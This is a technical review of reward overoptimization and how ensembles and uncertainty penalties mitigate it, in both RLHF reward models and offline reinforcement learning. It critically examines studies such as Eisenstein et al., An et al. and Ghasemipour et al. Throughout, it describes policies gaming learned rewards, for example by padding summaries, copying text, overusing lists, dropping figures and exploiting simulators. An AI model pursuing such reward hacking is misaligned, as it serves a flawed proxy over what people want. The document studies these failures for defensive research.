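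Wasserstein distributionally robust regret optimization considers all reward distributions within a certain distance of the learned reward. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must move to become another. The implemented version simplifies this to a budget ρ for each prompt, which limits the sum of the absolute errors in the average rewards of all possible responses.

Suppose three responses have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and ρ = 1.5. The worst case for value subtracts 1.5 from the score of the policy's most likely response. The worst case for regret adds 1.5 to the score of a response the policy should have chosen more often.

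| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the highest score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximize worst-case reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Minimize worst-case regret | 83%, 17%, 0% | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The policy that maximizes worst-case reward hedges so much that it has the highest worst-case regret. If the top response is really worth 4.5, this policy's reward is 3.25. The regret-based policy mostly follows the reward model's ranking but gives some probability to the second response in case it is the best.

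Wang and colleagues prove that when the learned ranking is correct, the regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward as the one that maximizes worst-case reward. But with a correct ranking, always choosing the highest-scoring response would be better still. Overoptimization happens where the ranking is wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The method also doesn't estimate which responses have unreliable scores. In training, it adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, so an overrated response can receive the bonus.

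In their experiments, the regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with at most 1.27 for a single reward model and 0.79 for maximizing worst-case reward. The 0.79 supports their claim that worst-case reward can be too cautious. The 1.43 is weaker evidence for regret as a target, because a simpler version of the method reached only 1.17, below both single-model baselines. The better version used a smoothed bonus and a budget that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. They also calibrated the budget and tuned other settings using a stronger reward model, which a developer may not have. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, which suits a method that relies on the ranking.

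### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger criticism in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can cause more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each policy further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, using the mean score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and tracked the policy's accuracy. They measured hacking by summing, over training, the amounts by which the proxy reward exceeded the true reward after rescaling.

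| | β = 0.310 | β = 1.000 | β = 2.379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative gap | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |
| Mean disagreement among reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |

The experiment doesn't establish that offline conservatism caused this pattern. Three settings would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The later training could also have produced the difference, because its KL coefficient was proportional to β. For the same amount of drift, the most conservative policy had a penalty nearly eight times as strong as the least conservative one.

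Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a high β makes responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, where the policy can exploit errors. The measurements mostly contradict this. The three policies had nearly the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, at 0.81 to 0.82. The distance from the training data fell as β rose, from about 0.175 to 0.163. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the unexpected distances and suggest that low variety interacts with disagreement in some other way, but the variety hardly changed. Their formal proposition is that entropy falls or stays the same as β rises, but in the appendix proof they derive the opposite.

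The hacking measure may be unreliable. It divides each reward by the sum of its value at the start of training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which is what the formula would give if measured accuracy started at zero and rose to about 36%. The cumulative measure counts negative gaps as zero, so ordinary learning in that run could have hidden any hacking.

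The three-step proof applies to a policy that maximizes a valid lower bound. The later stage of this experiment instead maximized the mean of three reward models, without a penalty for their disagreement, so even a clean replication would not contradict the proof.

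## Ensembles of value functions in reinforcement learning

Because a value function learns partly from its own estimates, its overestimates become part of its training data.

### How an overestimate moves backwards

Most methods in this area learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

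r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent currently rates best in s′. The highest-rated action tends to be an overrated one, for the same reason that the winner of a best-of-n search does. Here, though, the overestimate also enters the target for the step before.

Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a corridor with three positions. Moving forward from position 3 earns 1 point and ends the episode. Stopping at position 1 earns 2 points and also ends it. Jumping at position 3 ends it with nothing, but the recordings contain no jumps, and the network happens to value a jump at 5. With γ = 0.9, the estimates become:

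| Action | True value | One network | Lower of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Position 1, forward | 0.81 | 4.05 | 0.81 |
| Position 2, forward | 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| Position 3, forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 3, jump (never tried) | 0 | 5 | 0.4 |

With one network, the target for moving forward from position 2 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In the next round, the target at position 1 is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The robot now prefers going forward to stopping, even though the recordings include both actions and the original error is two steps away.

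If the robot could act during training, it would soon try the jump, receive no reward and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, however, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Nothing in the recordings contradicts the estimate of 5, so further training spreads the error to other estimates. The error can also grow, because the same network produces all the estimates. Raising the value of position 2 may raise the value of the jump as well, which raises the target again.

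### The lower of two estimates

The usual countermeasure is to train two value networks and put the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

The last column of the table shows what happens if a second network estimates the jump's value at 0.4. The lower of the two estimates is then below the value of going forward, so using it keeps the error from spreading. The algorithm TD3 introduced this rule in 2018 for agents that can still gather new experience.

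Two networks are often too few, because an agent may have many untried actions to choose from. Suppose 100 of them are worth 0, and each network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single network's highest estimate is about 2.5 on average. Taking the lower of two estimates for each action reduces this to about 1.4, and taking the lowest of ten reduces it to about −0.3.

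In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) measured how badly an algorithm with two value networks can perform when it learns from fixed data. They used D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that takes the lower of two value estimates, averaged 16.2 over 18 datasets, while imitating the recorded actions averaged 49.9.

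### Hundreds of value networks

An and colleagues then changed only the number of networks. They trained every network towards the same target, which used the lowest of the N networks' estimates, and trained the policy to maximize the lowest estimate as well.

Training brings the networks' estimates close together for recorded actions, but not for actions missing from the data. Taking the lowest estimate therefore reduces the value of the missing actions more. The lowest of 500 normally distributed estimates is on average 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, about twice as far as the lowest of 10. In a test with ten networks, An and colleagues found that the lowest estimate was much further below the mean for random actions than for recorded ones. The difference grew as they added networks.

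| Method | Average score | Value networks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.9 | none |
| SAC | 16.2 | 2 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 73.7 | 2 |
| Lowest of N | 84.5 | 10 to 500 |
| Lowest of N, with diversity penalty | 85.2 | 10 to 50 |

CQL, the strongest earlier method in this comparison, trains the value function to give lower values to the policy's actions and higher values to recorded ones. The policies trained on the minimum chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL's did, and still scored higher. An uncertainty penalty should have this advantage over a general penalty for choosing actions outside the data.

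Ten networks were enough for a running robot called HalfCheetah, but the one-legged Hopper needed 200 to 500. An and colleagues tuned the number for each robot. This requires test runs in the simulator, which a developer who has only recordings may not be able to do.

The networks were small, so using 500 of them only doubled SAC's training time, from 21 to 44 seconds per thousand steps, and raised memory use from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. An ensemble of 500 large language models would be infeasible.

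### When the networks' slopes agree

An and colleagues attributed the need for so many networks on Hopper to the gradients of the networks' estimates. An action here is a list of numbers, such as the force each motor applies, and each network's gradient gives the direction in which changing those numbers raises its estimate fastest.

Suppose two networks both value a recorded action at 5. Their gradients are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Raising the action's first number by 2 raises both estimates to 6.6, so the minimum is also 6.6. Raising the second number by 2 gives estimates of 6.2 and 3.8, so the minimum is 3.8. The policy will therefore change the first number, and if both networks are wrong about it, the minimum offers no protection. In general, for a small step of length k in direction w, the variance of the estimates is

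k² · wᵀ Var(∇Q) w,

where Var(∇Q) is the covariance matrix of the gradients. If all the gradients are nearly alike, the variance is small in every direction.

The gradients probably align in part because the networks have the same design and fit the same targets on the same data, though An and colleagues don't establish the cause. Performance on Hopper was worse when the gradients were more alike, but the measure used was the lowest similarity between any two networks' gradients, which tends to fall as networks are added. The correlation could therefore reflect the number of networks as much as the alignment of their gradients.

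Their remedy provides better evidence. They added a term to the training loss, weighted by η, that penalizes the average similarity between the networks' gradients at recorded actions. The table shows Hopper scores with 50 networks. The "medium" data comes from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and "medium-replay" contains everything recorded during that policy's training.

| Recordings | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
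|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

On the medium and expert data, an ensemble of 50 networks failed without the penalty and reached expert level with it. On the medium-replay data, the penalty wasn't needed, and on the random data it hurt performance.

The harm probably arises because the training term makes the networks disagree regardless of the data. If three networks have gradients of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, any change to the action lowers at least one estimate by at least half the length of the step. The minimum of the estimates then falls in every direction, even if a better action is nearby and the data are good enough to find it. Recordings of random actions cover many alternatives, so there is less need for this extra caution.

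Directly increasing the variance of the estimates worked much worse than the gradient penalty. On expert recordings of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the gradient penalty led to a return of 5,236, while the best of three attempts to increase the variance reached 511. In one attempt, the estimates grew until they overflowed. In another, their standard deviation was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, so taking the minimum estimate lowered the value of both. With the gradient penalty, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5.

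The penalty also helped with a dataset of only 5,000 steps, recorded while people controlled a simulated hand to turn a pen. The minimum alone scored 9.5, imitation scored 25.8, and the minimum with the penalty scored 52.1. On three harder tasks for the hand, no method scored much above 10.

### Shared and independent targets

In these ensembles, every network learns from one shared pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this is a mistake. They train each network towards a target based on its own estimate, r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′), and apply the penalty only when the policy uses the finished estimates.

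Their argument concerns infinitely wide networks, whose training follows exact equations. Let δ be a network's deviation from the ensemble mean due to its random starting weights, before any of it passes through the targets. Let C describe how the estimates for next steps depend on the values fitted at the recorded steps. Repeated training multiplies effects by B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … . The two methods then subtract different amounts:

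- independent targets: √(average of (Bδ)²)
- shared targets: B · √(average of δ²)

The first amount can't be negative, because it is the square root of an average of squares, but the second can be, because B may contain negative numbers, which arise from extrapolation. For example, if a network fits a straight line to two points, lowering one point raises the line beyond the other.

For example, suppose the networks' own deviations have standard deviations of 1 in situation X and 2 in situation Y, and each point added to the estimate for Y lowers the estimate for X by 0.9. With shared targets, the penalty subtracts 2 points from Y, which raises X by 1.8. The final penalty then subtracts 1 point from X, leaving it 0.8 points higher than it would be with no penalties. With independent targets, each network passes its own deviation at Y on to X. If the deviations at X and Y are independent,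 the combined standard deviation at X is √(1² + 1.8²) = 2.06, and the penalty subtracts 2.06 points.

Shared targets are not always too optimistic. If adding a point to Y raised X by 0.9, shared targets would subtract 2.8 from X, more than independent targets would.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how often the sign flips by generating 1,000 small random problems with linear models and discarding those in which training could diverge. In 221 of the remaining problems, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one action. The models had 60 inputs but were trained on only 25 recorded steps, so they had to extrapolate heavily.

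Shared targets did better on a second toy problem. An agent moved steadily right along a line towards a reward, and the recorded data had a gap in the middle. Estimates should be uncertain to the left of the gap, because the agent still has to cross it, and more certain to the right. Independent networks of ordinary size produced this pattern, but shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound. The pattern disappeared as the researchers made the networks wider under the theorem's assumptions, but it survived under a different scaling that lets wide networks learn features. The theorem therefore describes a somewhat unrealistic kind of network.

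The strongest evidence for independent targets comes from D4RL's mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of different recorded routes to reach a goal and is rewarded only there. The penalty subtracted 4 or 8 standard deviations, and most settings added a term similar to CQL's. IQL was the best previous method.

| Maze and recordings | CQL | IQL | 4 independent networks | 64 independent networks |
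|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

With shared targets, ensembles of 4 and 64 value functions failed completely in the medium and large mazes, whether the target used the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The code for the methods differs by only two lines.

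On the locomotion datasets that An and colleagues used, a shared minimum matched independent targets with four networks, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets. This seems to conflict with the success of the shared minimum in the earlier study. The number of networks may explain part of the difference, since An and colleagues used 10 for HalfCheetah and at least 200 for Hopper. They did not test the mazes, and Ghasemipour and colleagues did not test shared targets with a gradient penalty, so it is unclear whether that penalty would make shared targets work in a maze.

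Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three ensembles that need less compute because they share most of their weights, including one with separate heads on a common network. Training with 64 heads ran at 88% of the speed of a single network, while training with 64 full networks ran at about a ninth of that speed. Some of the three ensembles did well on the locomotion tasks, but with most settings all of them failed in the mazes. Three heads on one network were enough for Ahmed and colleagues' language reward model, but a value function must also carry each member's deviation through many steps, and shared layers may prevent this.

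Using independent ensemble members can hurt performance when agents collect their own data. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained ten agents that each generated a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. In most of 55 Atari games, the individual agents did worse than a single agent trained with the same total amount of data. They had trouble learning from actions that other agents chose. Letting the ten agents vote on each action often made up for the loss. These experiments concern exploration rather than penalties, but offline ensembles also have to learn from another policy's actions.

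### Value uncertainty from a single network

*From Curiosity to Caution* measured how unfamiliar a response was by the error of a trained predictor. For a value function, a familiar action can still lead to an unfamiliar state several steps later. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) adapts the prediction-error method to include those later steps.

They start with a random network g that never changes, and use it to invent a reward for every recorded step:

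r_g = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′).

With this reward, the correct value function is g. A second network, u, then learns a value function from the invented rewards in the usual way. It can recover g if the recordings cover everything the policy will do, but it may not otherwise. The squared difference (u − g)² serves as the uncertainty estimate.

In the corridor example, suppose the policy jumps at position 3. No recording includes a jump, so u keeps its random starting value there, say 0.2, while g is 1.0, which makes the error 0.8. When u learns the value of moving forward from position 2, the target carries over this error, scaled to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At position 1 the error is 0.65. The recordings include the forward moves from positions 1 and 2, but the uncertainty of those moves correctly includes the unknown jump ahead. If the policy moved forward at position 3 instead, all three errors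 would be zero.

Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble with independent targets. In practice they use one network with many heads. If that network is infinitely wide and has M heads, the average error has the same distribution as a variance estimated from M + 1 separate value functions.

The experiments tested the method in a grid world where an agent had to open a door of a given colour. The policy that collected the data was skilled but always failed in some situations, for example when the door was on the north wall. Before each task, the agent could reject the colours with the most uncertain values. The table shows average returns on the largest grids.

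| Method of rejecting tasks | Return |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.39 |
| Prediction error for the current step only | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainty | 6.72 |

The single network did about as well as 35 separate ones. Rejecting tasks based on the error for the current step did worse than rejecting them at random, because nearly every starting situation was familiar and the problems came later. The agents used uncertainty only to turn tasks down, not to train a policy against a penalized score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy could find actions for which the error is misleadingly small.

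The proofs by Zanger and colleagues and by Ghasemipour and colleagues also imply that disagreement among value functions indicates missing experience but not mistaken rewards. In both, the spread with independent targets depends on which steps the data contain, not on the rewards recorded there. If every recording gave a harmful action the same false reward, the networks could agree completely on its value.

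### Adding the annotators' disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines value disagreement with a second signal that concerns the reward itself. The agent chooses the action with the highest

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the mean of five value estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of three annotators' ratings. With the paper's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, this becomes μ/(1 + σ_m + σ_h). An action valued at 10 with a total uncertainty of 0.2 scores 8.3, while one valued at 12 with an uncertainty of 1.5 scores 4.8.

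In the main experiment, an agent crossed a small grid towards a goal worth 10 points. A trap on the way appeared to give 4 points but was harmful under the true reward. Singha reports that the method reduced trap visits by 93.7%. A comparison of its parts gave these results:

| Method | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
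| Discount for value disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Value disagreement fell as the agent became familiar with the trap, while annotator disagreement stayed high, which supports using both. But Singha simulated the annotators and made one of them five times as noisy at traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the traps by design. Real annotators who all liked the trap would give no warning. According to the appendix, the three annotators' ratings were also centred on the true reward, so averaging them would have exposed the trap.

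The discount reduced the observed return from 57.8 to 9.1, but much of the lost return was reward from the trap, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault. The true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, though it is doubtful that the agent learned the task. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and an episode lasts at most 40 steps, so one that wandered until time ran out would get exactly −4.0. The observed return of 9.1 is about what an agent would get by walking straight to the goal. Singha gives the gap between the observed and true returns as 3.2, but these two figures differ by 13.1.

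The method also limited Walker2d's return to about 110, which Singha treats as stable walking. Ordinary agents reached about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator. An and colleagues reached 5,236 with the same type of robot, so neither return probably represents good walking.

The formula's discount for uncertainty raises an action's score when its value is negative. An action valued at −4 with a total uncertainty of 1 scores −2, so it beats an action that is certainly worth −3. Singha proves that the discount lowers the score only for positive values, but an agent that receives a negative reward at every step can easily have negative ones. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty would avoid this problem.

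## Reward models with the same pretraining make the same mistakes

The value networks in those robot experiments all started from random weights, but an ensemble of reward models for language usually starts from a single pretrained model. Gleave and Irving suspected that this made the members of their ensembles too similar. Testing this requires several language models that differ only in their pretraining, which few researchers have because pretraining is expensive.

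### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, ran the test with their 25 reward models per task and size, five from each of five pretraining runs. The models were T5s, an older family of Google language models, with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed set the initial weights and also decided which part of a shared collection of web text a model saw, since no run got through all of it. The reward models covered three tasks:

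- summarizing Reddit posts, learned from people's comparisons of summaries
- continuing a conversation helpfully, learned from comparisons in Anthropic's dataset
- summarizing news articles without adding unsupported claims, learned from texts labelled for whether one supports another

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

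The reward models disagreed on optimized outputs. For each Reddit post, the researchers sampled 64 summaries, used one reward model to pick the best, and scored that summary with the other reward models. The table shows the average gain in score over a single random summary.

| Size | Model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
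| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

The models that shared the chooser's pretraining also scored its choices too high. Suppose a model's error is the sum of errors from its own fine-tuning, errors from its pretraining run and errors common to all 25 models. At 3 billion parameters, the chooser's fine-tuning accounts for 2.21 − 1.96 = 0.25 of the apparent gain, and its pretraining run accounts for 1.96 − 1.68 = 0.28. A finetune ensemble can average out the 0.25 but not the 0.28. The remaining 1.68 combines real quality with errors common to all 25 models, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot separate the two.

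Larger models did not close the gap between the chooser and the models with different pretraining, but the pretraining run accounted for less of it, 53% at the largest size compared with 73% at the smallest. On the conversation task, with 32 candidates, the run's share fell from 64% to 41%, while the total gap fell only from 0.36 to 0.33.

When two of the largest reward models shared pretraining, they picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% when they didn't.

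During reinforcement learning, the researchers repeatedly sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. This is encouraging for ensembles, because a penalty for disagreement can only work if the members start to disagree when the policy's outputs become unlike the data they were trained on.

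### Pretrain ensembles against finetune ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined the reward models into ensembles of five. A larger T5 reward model scored the responses, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the chosen response scored higher than one from the unoptimized policy. These results are for best-of-n with the mean rule, using 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for conversation.

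| Task and reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversation, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries at the largest size, averaging five fine-tuning runs gained 2 points, and varying the pretraining as well gained another 2.7. On conversation, varying the pretraining added only 1.1 points.

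Penalizing disagreement added little. Subtracting a standard deviation lowered the 90.0% to 89.5%, and taking the minimum lowered it to 88.3%. Among the pretrain ensembles, the penalties helped only the one with the smallest summary models, by about a point.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The next table shows the judge's average reward for Reddit summaries, again with the mean rule, as the KL coefficient β falls from 0.03 to 0.01, which lets the policy move further.

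| Reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

The middle row gives the strongest support for varying the pretraining, because the extra freedom hurt the policy under a single model or a finetune ensemble but helped it under a pretrain ensemble. Every policy got worse with the smallest reward models, and none did with the largest, where the two kinds of ensemble tied. The tie partly reflects the choice of rule, since the pretrain ensemble led by 2.43 to 2.21 with the median.

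The T5 judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it probably made some of the same errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to compare pairs of responses. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles over single models. However, win rates in reinforcement learning fell more often under PaLM 2 than under the T5 judge as the policy moved away from its starting point, which showed that the T5 judge had missed some of the reward hacking.

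These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, who stopped overoptimization with a finetune ensemble and a small KL penalty. The labels are probably the main reason, since an ensemble can average out random flips but not the consistent biases of human annotators. The measurements also differed, since Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL during a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each β. A policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference policy, so it may not have fully exploited the reward model.

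Eisenstein and colleagues think an earlier experiment at Anthropic had a related weakness. Researchers there trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, optimized a policy against one and scored the result with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy drifted. But both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the second may have missed errors it shared with the first.

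### Hacks that survived

To see what the ensembles missed, the researchers examined policies trained against the mean of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models. They found five large changes in the outputs:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the conversation responses in the preference data contained a list, and after training about half of the policy's responses did.
- **Length.** Reddit summaries became twice as long.
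- **Copying.** The longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with its post also doubled.
- **Brevity.** News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- **Missing numbers.** The same news summaries contained far fewer figures.

Averaging the members did not help because policies trained against the individual members changed in similar ways. Lists are a partial exception, since only three of the five members, used alone, produced policies that wrote lists about half the time. The other two may still have scored lists well, because a policy can fail to discover a format that would have scored well. But for the ensemble, the researchers tracked these changes only under the mean rule, so the minimum might have restrained the lists.

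The five changes may also not all be mistakes. A list is often a good way to answer a question, and the evidence against these lists is that they are far more common than in the data, not that people disliked them. The missing numbers result from what the reward measures. A summary without figures can't contain a wrong one, so it deserves a high score if only factual consistency counts. The reward doesn't measure informativeness, and an ensemble of models trained to score only factual consistency wouldn't measure it either. On this task, pretrain ensembles did about as well as finetune ensembles, and neither did much better than a single model.

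Using a larger reward model may reduce length exploitation, the best-known of these hacks, more than adding more reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable when the same training recipe used a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

### Data, representation and extrapolation

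Ensemble members can make the same error because they share preference data, share a pretrained representation, or extrapolate in similar ways. The reward hacks that ensembles fail to prevent include likely examples of each.

The direction of the length and copying hacks comes from the preference data. In the Reddit comparisons, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more from the post. Every ensemble member learns this pattern from the same comparisons, whatever its pretraining, so adding more members trained on them would not remove the error. Comparisons from other annotators, or pairs matched for length, might remove it.

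The data does not explain the lists as easily, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. One possibility is that the pretrained models represent lists and thorough answers in similar ways, so a reward model that learns to reward thoroughness also rewards lists. Another is that people preferred lists for some questions and disliked them for others, which would not show in the overall rates. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test either explanation. If the first is right, their pretrain ensembles could remove only part of the error, because the five pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew on the same web text. The runs differed by chance, but not in anything that models reliably learn from that text.

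Extrapolation explains why a slight preference in the data became a doubling in length. Suppose five reward models add 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points for each unit of extra length. They agree closely on ordinary summaries. On a summary with 5 extra units, their scores for length range from 9 to 11, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If people would give no credit for that much padding, all five models are wrong by about 10 points, and a penalty on the standard deviation would need a weight of about 14 to cancel the error. The models disagree more as summaries get further from the data, but their disagreement reflects how much their slopes differ, not how far the trend can be trusted.

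Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but are too confident far from the training data, which is where optimization takes the policy. The researchers recommend measures that explicitly represent distance from the preference data, as the last-layer formula does in feature space.

### Values inherited from the base model

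Comparing T5 models that differ only by seed shows that pretraining matters, but not what reward models inherit from it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for inherited values in ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

The method is to ask a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have the reward model score many possible words. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

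To test this systematically, the researchers used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (success, skills, freedom) and communion (love, friends, family). They asked 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models do not simply score certain words higher regardless of the question. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words for the greatest thing, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

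A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, so those differences may have little to do with values.

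The ten reward models also differed in their developers and their data, so Christian and colleagues examined the base models. They measured the probability that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assigned to each word as an answer. The same split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it was present before anyone trained a reward model.

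They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. By the formula behind direct preference optimization, the reward that would turn a model with probabilities p into one with probabilities q is β log(q/p), plus a constant for each prompt. This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

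For example, suppose one word's probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ and another's from 10% to 50%. The unweighted log ratios are 9.2 and 1.6, so the first change looks more important. The weighted scores are 0.00000005 and 0.48.

With a small Gemma model as p and a small Llama model as q, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,000 words and word fragments, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

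### How much preference data it takes to remove them

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, the gap shrank with more data, but it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove it.

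That number doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two publicly released reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. But their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its leanings too.

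These runs trained low-rank adapters, which limit how far a model can move from its starting point, so training all the weights might erase more of the biases. The training curves also come from a single question with one-word answers. Christian and colleagues expect policies trained with these reward models to pick up the biases, but they did not train any such policies.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did study policies. They trained policies using all eight combinations of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods, then measured how each policy balanced honesty against kindness when commenting on, for example, a friend's bad cake. The base model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the method. Skills, like values, seem to carry over from the base model. In *RewardBench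 2* (2025), reward models appeared to keep specific capabilities that their base models had gained in earlier training.

These differences show that the base model determines a reward model's preferences where the comparisons do not. They are not errors in themselves, since neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. But five reward models built on the same Llama model would tend to share these preferences, and their agreement would look like confidence even though it came from the base model.

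### Mixing base models

Few developers can afford to pretrain five large models, but anyone can download base models from five companies. These models differ in data and design as well as seed, so they should share fewer errors than the T5 models did.

Whether the added disagreement is useful depends on what the models disagree about. Suppose a Llama-based reward model scores "Freedom" 5, "Love" 3 and "Health" 4, and a Gemma-based one scores them 3, 5 and 4. Each word has a mean of 4, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers "Freedom" and "Love" to 3 and leaves "Health" at 4, so "Health" wins. This caution is reasonable because the comparisons evidently didn't settle the question, but the result isn't evidence that people prefer health. If the developer adds a Qwen-based model that gives the same scores as the Gemma-based one, the mean rises to 4.3 for "Love" and falls to 3.7 for "Freedom".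 Ranking by the mean would then favour "Love" because of the developer's arbitrary choice of models.

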